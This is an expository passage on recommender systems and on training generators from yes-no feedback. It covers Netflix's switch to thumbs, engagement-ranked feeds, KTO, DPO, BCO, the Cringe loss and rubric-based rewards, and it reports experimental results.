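The recommender learns to rank items that other people made. The tearjerker's qualities come from its writers, actors and editors, and the recommender stores only two numbers for it. Those numbers are enough to distinguish it from a farce, but they contain too little information for anyone to make the film from them.

A scorer can also be wrong often and still be useful. Suppose Dev would like one film in twenty overall, and half of the scorer's top picks. Ten recommendations would contain about five films he likes, while ten random films would have only about a 40% chance of including even one. But the scorer has had little training in rejecting films with no ending or no sound, because studios rarely release them.

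### Netflix replaces stars with thumbs

In 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* says the main reason was that stars confused members. They knew stars from shopping sites, where a rating feeds a public average, and many didn't realise that on Netflix their stars adjusted their own suggestions. When Netflix tested thumbs instead, ratings activity tripled. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reports that the test took place in 2016 with hundreds of thousands of users.

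It is unclear whether Netflix gained or lost information by switching from stars to thumbs. A star rating can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a thumb up to 1 bit, so three thumbs could carry slightly more than one star rating. But in Villemaud and colleagues' noise-free model, yes-no answers need four times as many users as a five-star scale, so three times as many ratings would fall a little short. Neither calculation accounts for members who misunderstood the stars. Netflix's post gives no figures on whether members enjoyed its suggestions more afterwards, and the 200% increase only measures how often they rated something.

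With the buttons, Netflix also asked members a different question. A thumbs-up means that the member likes a title and wants similar ones. A thumbs-down means that the member wants Netflix to stop suggesting the title, which they may not have watched. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up* (2017) reports that Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice president of product, saw a big gap between how people rated things and what they watched. His example was a viewer who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. The viewer may well have rated both honestly, but the ratings reflected what they admired, which is a poor guide to what they will choose to watch.

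### What people click and what they say they want

Social media feeds rely on behaviour even more heavily. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users wanted the tweets the algorithm picked.

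In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user these tweets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see more like it.

Users preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to the chronological ones by only 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations, and the tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted.

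Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the users' answers. They scored each yes as 1, each "indifferent" as 0 and each no as −1, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. But it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

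The third feed is close to a best case because it used answers that people had already given about those tweets. A working system would have to predict those answers, and platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks. But the pool of tweets was tiny and engagement ranking had picked half of it, so a feed that could draw on all of a platform's tweets might do better.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of engagement cause this misalignment. The researchers measured the personal values of 715 American users of X, such as caring or tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts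 correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The users' own likes agreed with their values, at 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans, and their reposts agreed more closely. Their replies hardly did, at −0.07 and 0.06. People often reply to posts they object to, and X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then promotes more posts like them. They haven't tested this causal explanation, and their engagement data covers only 961 events from 149 people.

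The log records a like and a reply as a single bit each. A like is fairly close to a yes-no judgement, but a reply shows only that the post provoked a response. The results suggest that counting every reaction as approval is a bigger problem in these feeds than the coarseness of the signals.

### Does satisfying preferences justify a recommender?

Researchers often assume that a recommender would be good for people if it ranked posts by preferences they would stand by. They describe a recommender as estimating what people prefer and finding items to match, and they take people to be better off when their preferences are satisfied.

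In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that this justification is defective because recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They say it relies on old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore question whether recommenders work with genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare. Better prediction wouldn't remove this doubt, because predicting every click correctly wouldn't show that the clicks made people's lives better. Recommendations also influence the clicks that the system predicts, since someone shown only sad films will mostly click on sad films.

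*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior (2026)* proposes one response to the problem. It observes that two people may visit the same places and still weigh the journey against the enjoyment very differently. If a recommender suggests one person's favourite café to the other, that person could ride a bus for an hour to drink a coffee they barely enjoy. The paper proposes estimating each person's net benefit and, when that benefit is uncertain or probably negative, suggesting something safer or nothing at all.

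This needs an absolute estimate of whether an outing is worth it, which a model trained only to order pairs doesn't provide. It also leaves Khosrowi and Beck's philosophical question largely open, because someone still has to explain why the model's estimate of a person's net utility is the right measure of their welfare. But a recommender that can decline to recommend would avoid some of the cases where preference and welfare differ.

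### Most "generative recommenders" don't make anything new

*Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) uses its own label, Gen-RecSys, for any system that combines generative AI with recommendation. The label covers models that make new images or videos, and also models that generate only the identifiers of items already in the catalogue, so a "generative recommender" may not create any new content.

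The identifier kind is often called generative retrieval, and *Preference Discerning with LLM-Enhanced Generative Retrieval* (Paischer, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Older systems store a list of numbers for every item and search for the items whose lists best match the user's. Generative retrieval gives each item a short code, called a semantic ID. One network turns the item's description into a list of numbers, and another converts that list into a few code symbols, so that similar items get similar codes. A model then takes the codes of the items a user has already chosen and generates the code of the next one, symbol by symbol, much as a language model generates a sentence.

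If each code has four positions with 256 options each, there are about 4.3 billion possible codes, and a catalogue of a million films would use fewer than one in 4,000 of them. The unused codes don't refer to any film, so a model that writes one hasn't invented a new film.

Paischer and colleagues' system, Mender, also takes as input preferences in plain words, which a language model infers from the user's past reviews. People who checked these inferred preferences judged about 75% of them correct. Mender beat earlier generative-retrieval models on most parts of a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a recommender respects a stated dislike. It still outputs the code of an existing product. Meta's HSTU and OneRec, from the video company Kuaishou, belong to the same family.

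A model's architecture does little to determine whether it writes text or ranks it. xAI adapted X's 2026 ranking model from the code of Grok-1, a language model that writes text, but in the feed the ranking model only orders posts that people have already written.

### Steering an image generator with ratings

Dev's factors are (−1, −1), so he likes films that are sad and slow. No film in the table is both. The model would give a film with factors (−1, −1) a score of 2, twice the score of the weepie or the documentary. If a film generator took the same two numbers as input, we could ask it to make that film.

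*Zahir*, by the artist and programmer Ryan Murdock, writing as Advadnoun (2024), started from FLICKR-AES, a collection of photographs in which different users had rated some of the same images. It ran matrix factorisation on the ratings, but also required each photograph's factors to stay close to the numbers that CLIP assigns to it. CLIP is a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, and some image generators accept these lists as input. Such a generator can therefore use a user's factors to make a picture for that user without a written prompt.

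Advadnoun reports that the first pictures were reasonably close to the author's own taste, with only tens of ratings. Users who liked similar images also had similar factors. The author could then rate the generated pictures, add those ratings to the table and generate again. This quickly led to pictures the author found compelling, although by then nobody else's ratings were contributing. A follow-up from June 2025, Preference Prior, replaces the factorisation with a model that takes a sequence of images someone liked and predicts the CLIP numbers of another image they would like.

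The generator could already make pictures, and the user's factors only determined what kind it made. The quality therefore comes from the generator instead of a catalogue, but the generator doesn't limit the scores as a catalogue does. In a catalogue, even the highest-scoring item is a film that somebody finished and released. A film with factors (−10, −10) would get a score of 20 from Dev, but the formula doesn't show whether such a film would be watchable.

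*Zahir* is at best suggestive evidence that ratings can steer a generator towards one person's taste. Its input was ratings, which can carry more information than likes. The author also judged the results, without a blind comparison against pictures made from another user's factors or from an average of everyone's. Only such a comparison would show how much the author's own ratings added, since an attractive picture might have come from the generator's general ability to make attractive pictures.

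## Can yes-no labels teach a generator to produce better outputs?

Yes-no labels can teach a generator to produce approved kinds of output much more often if it already produces them sometimes. They are far less useful for teaching it to do something it almost never does, or to tell which of two approved outputs is better. Both limits would remain even if every label were correct.

### The best a generator can do

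With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, developers maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is the price of each nat of divergence. As Ethayarajh and colleagues explain, this problem has an exact solution:

p_best(y) = p_reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best generator writes the same texts as the reference model, but in different proportions.

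Suppose a reader asks for goldfish poems and approves every limerick but no other poem. Each limerick has a reward of 1, and every other poem has a reward of 0. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the weight of each limerick by exp(5), or about 148, and leaves other weights unchanged. If the reference model writes limericks 10% of the time, their total weight becomes 14.8, compared with 0.9 for all other poems, so the best generator writes limericks about 94% of the time. Drawing 27 poems from the reference model and keeping a limerick if there is one would succeed about as often.

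Now suppose the reader approves only palindromes, poems that read the same backwards, and the reference model writes one in a million tries. The same multiplication raises their share to about 0.015%, or one poem in 6,700. Writing only palindromes would earn a reward of 1, but it would diverge from the reference model by ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. At 0.2 per nat, the penalty would be 2.8, compared with 0.46 for writing only limericks.

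If β were lowered to 0.05, the best generator would write palindromes 99.8% of the time. Developers can also train in rounds, using each round's generator as the next round's reference model. At β = 0.2, three rounds would raise the share of palindromes to about 77%. But both calculations assume that training can find the palindromes. Unless a person wrote some as examples, a reader would have to go through about a million poems to approve the first one. A low β also gives the generator more freedom to exploit errors in a learned score, which a later section covers.

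### Passable and excellent outputs get the same reward

Every approved output has its weight multiplied by the same factor of 148, so approved outputs keep their relative odds. If the reference model writes passable limericks 9% of the time and excellent ones 1% of the time, the best generator writes passable ones 85% of the time and excellent ones 9% of the time. Excellent limericks become nine times as common, but passable ones still outnumber them nine to one.

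To estimate the loss, we can assume that the quality of the reference model's poems is normally distributed. If the reader approves every poem above the median, approved poems are on average 0.80 standard deviations better than the mean. The best of 100 poems is on average 2.51 standard deviations better than the mean. A 0/1 reward can't move the generator's average from 0.80 towards 2.51, because every approved poem scores 1.

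A stricter reader helps, up to a point. This table uses the same formula with β = 0.2 and assumes perfect labels:

| Share of poems the reader approves | Average quality of approved poems | Approved share after training | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 99.3% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 94.3% | 1.64 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 88.7% | 1.82 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 60.0% | 1.59 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 12.9% | 0.43 |

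Quality is measured in standard deviations above the reference model's average. A reader who wants excellent poems should set a high threshold for saying yes, but not so high that the generator hardly ever meets it. As the generator improves, the reader can raise the threshold and label a new batch.

The other solution is to use approval rates instead of single answers. Suppose one poem gets a yes 95% of the time and another 99%. If the reward is the approval rate, the better poem's relative odds rise by only 22%, since exp(0.04/0.2) = 1.22. If the reward is u − t, the quality gap from the first section, they rise by a factor of nearly 4,000. The reward model's score can therefore strongly favour the better poem, but only if the model has learned the difference correctly. Measuring that difference directly takes hundreds of yes-no answers per poem.

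### DPO

The formula also works backwards. If we know how much training has changed an output's probability, we can calculate the reward for which that change would have been optimal:

r(y) = β × log(p_trained(y) / p_reference(y)) + β × log Z

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to train a generator on comparisons without a separate reward model. Z is a sum over every possible text, so it is impractical to calculate. But it is the same for two responses to the same request, so it cancels when DPO subtracts the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's. DPO puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the generator to make people's actual choices more probable.

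DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so the loss can fall even when the generator writes the preferred response less often. With β = 0.1, if the preferred response becomes half as likely as before and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, call this "unlearning" and add a term to the loss that keeps the preferred response's probability up. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, describe the same tendency and link it to models that drift away from the patterns in their examples.

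### How KTO works

With a yes-no label there is no second response, so Z doesn't cancel. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) deals with this by comparing each output with an average. Its implied reward is the change in an output's log-probability:

r = log(p_trained(y) / p_reference(y))

For example, if training makes each of the 50 tokens in an approved poem 20% more likely, r = 50 × ln 1.2 = 9.1 nats.

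The average is the reference point, z0. In theory, z0 is the average of r over the trained generator's outputs, which equals the KL divergence between the trained generator and the reference model. Sampling those outputs is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z0 by pairing each request in a training batch with the response to a different request. They average r over these mismatched pairs and set the estimate to zero if the average is negative.

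The reference point makes it harder to reduce the loss through crude changes. If the generator became more likely to write the goldfish poem in response to any request, z0 would tend to rise along with r, so the gap between them would grow much less than r. To widen the gap, the generator has to learn what made the poem suitable for this request.

KTO then passes the gap through a value function. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. They found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, feel losses more than equal gains, and become less sensitive to further changes as the gain or loss grows. Kahneman and Tversky's own formula is numerically unstable in training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replace it with the logistic function:

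value of a yes = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z0))

value of a no = λ_U × σ(β × (z0 − r))

In KTO, β controls how quickly the value levels off. If z0 is 2 and β is 0.1, the approved poem with r = 9.1 and a weight of 1 has a value of σ(0.71) = 0.67. If the reader had rejected the poem, its value would be 0.33. The loss for each example is its weight minus its value, so training raises the probability of approved outputs and lowers that of rejected ones.

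The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable outputs. They replace the loss aversion in Kahneman and Tversky's formula, and developers can also use them to correct an imbalance in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend that the total weight of the yeses be between 1 and 1.5 times that of the nos. For seven approved poems and thirteen rejected ones, with λ_U at 1, this gives a λ_D between 1.9 and 2.8. If avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones, as in preventing toxic replies, they suggest giving the nos more weight.

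These terms all concern texts that somebody has already labelled. KTO can still affect new poems because the generator uses the same parameters for every text, so an adjustment that makes one approved limerick more likely usually makes other limericks more likely too.

### Examples that stop counting

Each example pushes on the generator with a strength proportional to

σ(βz) × (1 − σ(βz)), where z = r − z0

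The push is greatest when z is zero. With β = 0.1, it falls to 42% of its maximum when z is 20 nats from zero in either direction, and to about 3% when z is 50 nats away.

This saves effort when an approved output is already much more likely, because it needs no further push. But it also carries a risk. If the reader approves a strange, unrhymed poem and rejects many similar ones, the rejections may make the approved poem so much less likely that its yes has almost no effect. That helps if the yes was a mistake, but if the reader did love the poem, the generator loses the most informative label in the set. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit in this way, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

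KTO also handles disagreement differently from a model that estimates approval rates. Suppose an output gets a yes with probability p and both weights are 1. Its average loss is p − (2p − 1) × σ(βz). Whenever p is above one half, a larger z lowers the loss, so training keeps making the output more likely whether 60% or 99% of people approve. This effect is about five times stronger at 99% than at 60%, but less than a tenth stronger at 99% than at 95%. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for contradictory comparisons. KTO increases the relative likelihood of the response that the majority prefers, while DPO can leave the minority's choice more likely. They also warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

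### What the KTO experiments found

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on seven older language models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether each model's responses were better than the example responses in the data. After an initial round of training on good examples, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that round, KTO did better than DPO on the three Llama models, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. The two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models.

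The most striking result came from a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that a language model had rated, and then ran standard tests:

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO with one output per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
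| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins according to an AI judge) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

The shape of KTO's loss seems to explain most of its 13.5-point lead over DPO in mathematics. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a value function curved like DPO's, its mathematics score dropped to 42.5. Removing the reference point lowered the score by 4 points. The lead doesn't show that yes-no labels contain more information than comparisons, because KTO's labels came from splitting the same comparisons DPO used, which can only lose information.

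KTO also did better than DPO in a small test with human annotators. They compared responses from two versions of another model, Mistral 7B, with the example responses in the OpenAssistant dataset. They preferred the KTO version's response in 72.9% of comparisons and the DPO version's in 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, at 65.2% against 60.0%. The human judgements are better evidence of what readers like than a mathematics test, though the requests came from one dataset and the researchers left out any that needed specialist knowledge.

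Real feedback is often lopsided, so Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Llama-7B on all the undesirable examples but randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable ones, raising λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. But DPO was a weak baseline here, because they found that for models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference training added almost nothing to ordinary training on good examples.

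### Whose yes was it?

Almost all of these yes labels came from the split comparisons described in the first section, not from people judging single outputs. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves call the assumption behind the split naive.

Splitting also gives each request one yes and one no, so the two labels are equally common and cover the same topics. Ratings from users who press a thumb button have neither property. One test removed the equal numbers by discarding desirable examples, and another removed the pairs by keeping one output per prompt. With one output per prompt, KTO had 72% less data from OpenAssistant and still won 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO, a gap within the margin of error. But in both tests, a yes still meant that the output had been preferred to another.

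The experiments suggest that a generator can learn about as well from comparisons turned into single labels as from the comparisons themselves. They don't show how well it would learn from a reader who marks twenty poems one at a time and whose threshold for a yes shifts along the way.

### Turning the generator into a classifier

In Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), Jung and colleagues train the generator so that its implied reward, β × log(p_trained/p_reference), predicts whether an output got a yes. They use the same loss that trains a preference model on yes-no labels.

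On paired data, the classifier's loss is always greater than DPO's. Reducing it therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classifier scores each response separately. For a winner with reward a and a loser with reward b, DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(b−a)), and the classifier's loss is log((1 + e^(−a)) × (1 + e^b)). Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 + e^(b−a) plus two positive terms, e^(−a) and e^b.

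This upper bound can be loose. If the winner has a reward of 5 and the loser 3, DPO's loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 3.06, because the classifier counts the loser's positive score as a mistake. Subtracting 4 from both rewards lowers the classifier's loss to 0.63 and leaves DPO's unchanged. The dataset-wide threshold δ from the first section is meant to make this kind of adjustment.

In principle, BCO can rank approved outputs, which a 0/1 reward can't. A classifier that predicts a 99% approval rate for one poem and 95% for another gives the first a higher reward. Unlike KTO, BCO also learns most from the labels it predicts worst, so it still learns from the strange poem, but mistaken labels affect it more.

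Yes-no labels are also harder to learn from when approval rates differ between topics. Suppose users approve most of a chatbot's stories and reject most of its code. The labels then mainly show that it writes stories better than code, and they don't show clearly how to improve the code. The chatbot also can't make all its responses to a request more likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. Jung and colleagues correct for the different approval rates by weighting the rejected responses. If 80% of the labels on a kind of request are yeses, each rejected response to it has a weight of 4. If only 20% are yeses, the weight is 0.25. After weighting, the rejected responses have roughly the same mix of topics as the approved ones.

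To test the correction, researchers took most of the yeses from one kind of task and most of the nos from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both labels, KTO made the model worse than before on the task with mostly nos, while BCO still improved the model there.

Jung and colleagues report weaker results for KTO than its inventors did. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of comparisons, KTO improved the models about half as much as DPO did. On yes-no labels made from UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores, KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model in two of three cases, while BCO improved it in all three. These labels are closer to real yes-no judgements because each response had its own score, but a language model gave the scores and GPT-4 judged the results. In the version published in 2025, Jung and colleagues also tested BCO on five-point ratings of responses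 to real users' queries and again report consistent improvements.

### The same comparisons, split and unsplit

The Cringe loss gives a cleaner comparison because it has both yes-no and pairwise versions. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained the same model with both versions on the same data.

The yes-no version raises the probability of every token in an approved response. Rejected responses are harder to learn from, because a no doesn't show what the generator should have written instead. If training only lowers the probability of a rejected token, other tokens become more likely, and these may be rare or worse. The Cringe loss therefore picks an alternative from the tokens to which the generator already assigns the highest probability at that point, and trains the generator to score it above the rejected token.

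The pairwise version does the same, but first checks how much more likely the winner is than the loser. Once the gap is wide enough, the pair has little further effect, and training concentrates on pairs the generator still gets wrong. Separate labels don't allow this check because they don't show which outputs form a pair.

Xu and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on example responses. They used 10,000 human comparisons and split them for the yes-no version. In a second round, a reward model labelled the Cringe models' new responses. An AI judge then compared each model's responses with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

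| Training | Win rate after one round | Win rate after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Example responses only | 36.7% | – |
| Yes-no Cringe | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0% | 54.7% |

Splitting the comparisons into separate yes-no labels lowered the win rate by 6 to 7 points relative to keeping the pairs. But the yes-no version still raised the win rate substantially, by 11 points in two rounds, which is about three-fifths of the pairwise version's gain. Some of that improvement came from the extra labels supplied by the reward model.

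In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, to stop repeating itself. Here the labels really were absolute, since software can check whether a text repeats a three-word sequence. The original model repeated about 15 such sequences per response, compared with 0.9 in human text. Yes-no training removed most of the repetition but did not bring the model's texts closer to what people had written. Pairwise training removed slightly more repetition and also brought the texts closer.

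### Image generators and other diffusion models

Diffusion models make an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. The probability of the finished image is hard to calculate because many sequences of steps could lead to it. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) avoids this calculation by applying KTO to each step. If a person liked the finished image, training makes the steps that led to it more likely.

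Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between pairs of images. An image counted as a yes if it had won at least once, even if it had lost every other comparison. This gave 237,530 yeses and 690,538 nos.

The researchers then collected 300 responses from people who saw two images for the same prompt and picked the better one. People preferred the KTO model's image to the original model's 75% of the time. They preferred it to the image from a model trained only on the approved images 72% of the time, so the generator probably learned from the rejected images too. Against a published model trained with DPO, the KTO model's win rate was 69%, but two of the automatic scorers gave it win rates of only 52% and 53%.

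These win rates show that the generator's images improved on average, but the labels came from many people, so we can't conclude that the generator learned any one person's taste.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, did something similar for text. They used LLaDA, a language model that fills in a whole passage over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Because the exact probability of a response is again impractical to calculate, they used an estimated lower bound instead. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in 65.9% of cases on one dataset and 62.3% on another, after adjusting for ties. Removing some of the approved responses hurt results more than removing some of the rejected ones.

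It remains unclear which method makes the best use of yes-no labels. The head-to-head results for KTO, BCO and the Cringe loss all come from researchers introducing one of the methods they compared. Recent papers don't settle the question. Jindal and colleagues measure win rates against an untrained version of the same model, and Afanasyev and Iov describe KTO but test against other methods. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* uses yes-no labels to adapt models to individual users.

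### When a checker gives the yes

Developers also train language models with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics and programming. A program compares the final answer with the known answer, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This has worked very well, which may mean that a generator needs only yes-no feedback.

In these tasks, a yes-no label captures nearly everything that matters. Two correct answers to a sum are equally correct, so giving them the same reward loses nothing. But a reader may like one approved poem much more than another, and the label doesn't record that difference.

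A checker can also label as many new outputs as the generator can write. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Afanasyev and Iov outline, the generator makes several attempts at the same problem. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight fail, they score the same and the generator learns nothing from them. But the software can run another thousand attempts overnight and find successes too rare for a human reader to come across.

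Checkers cover only what someone has written a check for. A program that is slow or hard to read but passes every test gets the same reward as a fast, readable one.

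## Is it better to ask several specific yes-no questions than one general one?

Software can check whether code passes a test, but not whether an essay is convincing. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, a reward for the right answer doesn't assess the reasoning behind it. People and language models can judge both essays and reasoning by answering yes-no questions. We can replace the general question of whether a reader approves of an essay with specific ones, such as whether its facts are right, whether it follows the instructions or whether the second paragraph repeats the first. Developers call a list of such questions a checklist or a rubric.

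Suppose a teacher would give two essays a general yes. On eight specific questions, the essays differ on five:

| Question | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it answer the question set? | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Are its facts correct? | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Does it give evidence for its claims? | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it deal with an objection? | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Does it keep to the word limit? | 0.7 | Yes | No |
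| Does it state its argument at the start? | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Does it avoid repetition? | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it end well? | 0.3 | No | Yes |

If essay A ignores objections and essay B gets facts wrong, a general yes to each would reward them equally, but answers to specific questions would identify each flaw. Eight yes-no answers can carry up to eight bits of information, though related questions tend to get the same answer, which lowers the total.

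### From eight answers to one score

Training usually needs a single number, so developers take a weighted average:

score = Σ (weight × answer) / Σ weight

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The table's weights for essential, important and optional criteria come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Essay A scores 3.7/5 = 0.74 and essay B scores 3.3/5 = 0.66. If all eight questions counted equally, B would win by six yeses to five, so the ranking depends on someone's choice of weights.

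The formula also assumes that a yes is worth the same whatever the other answers are. B loses a full point for its false facts, but gets it back by dealing with an objection (0.7) and stating its argument at the start (0.3). Many teachers would say that nothing makes up for false facts. A stricter rule could require a yes to every question, but then both essays would fail. The formula also counts the same property twice when questions overlap.

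### Marking the part that is wrong

Questions can also be about parts of an output. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark three kinds of error in a language model's answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent clauses; sentences containing false or unverifiable claims; and information missing from the answer as a whole. Marking took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs.

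The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. During training, the generator received +1 for each clause and each sentence where the reward models predicted no error, and −1 where they predicted one. It also received a score for completeness at the end. The researchers compared this generator with one trained on people's overall comparisons.

People then judged the results on 200 test questions. The generator trained on marked errors made fewer errors of fact and relevance. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, it won in 30.5% of cases and lost in 24.5%, with the rest tied. This gap of 61 wins to 49 could easily be chance, so the evidence that people preferred its answers overall is weak.

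Removing the relevance reward model showed the effect of leaving an important question off the list. The answers became about 76% longer, and the generator copied large amounts of text from its source passages. Its completeness score rose sharply because copying so much text left little out.

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected similar marks for 18,000 generated images. Three people marked the places in each image that were implausible, such as a hand with too many fingers, or that didn't match the prompt. They also marked the words in the prompt that the image got wrong, and gave the image four scores out of 5. A model trained on this data predicted people's plausibility scores with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.39 for a version of CLIP trained on the same scores. Liang and colleagues used their model's predictions to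 repaint only the faulty regions of an image.

### Checklists that models write and answer

Marking errors by hand is slow, and more recent work mostly uses language models instead. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model write checklists for 130,000 instructions people had given to chatbots. For "Translate to Spanish: 'Hello how are you doing?'", the questions on the checklist are whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation.

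The same model then scored each response on each question from 0 to 100, even though the questions are yes-no, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. Where software could check an item, such as whether a certain word appeared, they included its result in the average. They chose the response with the higher weighted average as the winner of each pair, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs using DPO.

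One baseline comes close to testing this section's question, because it used the same judge and almost the same prompt but asked for one general score instead of a score per question. Another baseline used Skywork, a leading reward model.

| Test | Before | Skywork | Judge, one general score | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions followed, strict) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
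| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The checklist beat the general score on all five tests, by 4 to 8 points. The software checks explain only part of this, since the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them. But Skywork did better than the checklist on both tests of general requests, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists seem to work best when the instruction specifies what a good response must contain. A request for a funny poem contains far fewer requirements to turn into checklist questions.

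### Does the judge need to answer each question?

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, usually from a reference answer, and another language model judged the responses. In one experiment they also used rubrics written by physicians. They tested the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics:

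| What the judge had, besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than answering each item separately and applying the weighted average. Specific questions may therefore help largely by telling a judge what to look for. A judge who gives a single rating can still decide that a false fact ruins an otherwise good answer.

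A test scored with rubrics probably favours a generator trained on rubrics. Training on rubrics also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms over training with a judge that had no rubric, so matching the test's format doesn't explain all of the gain.

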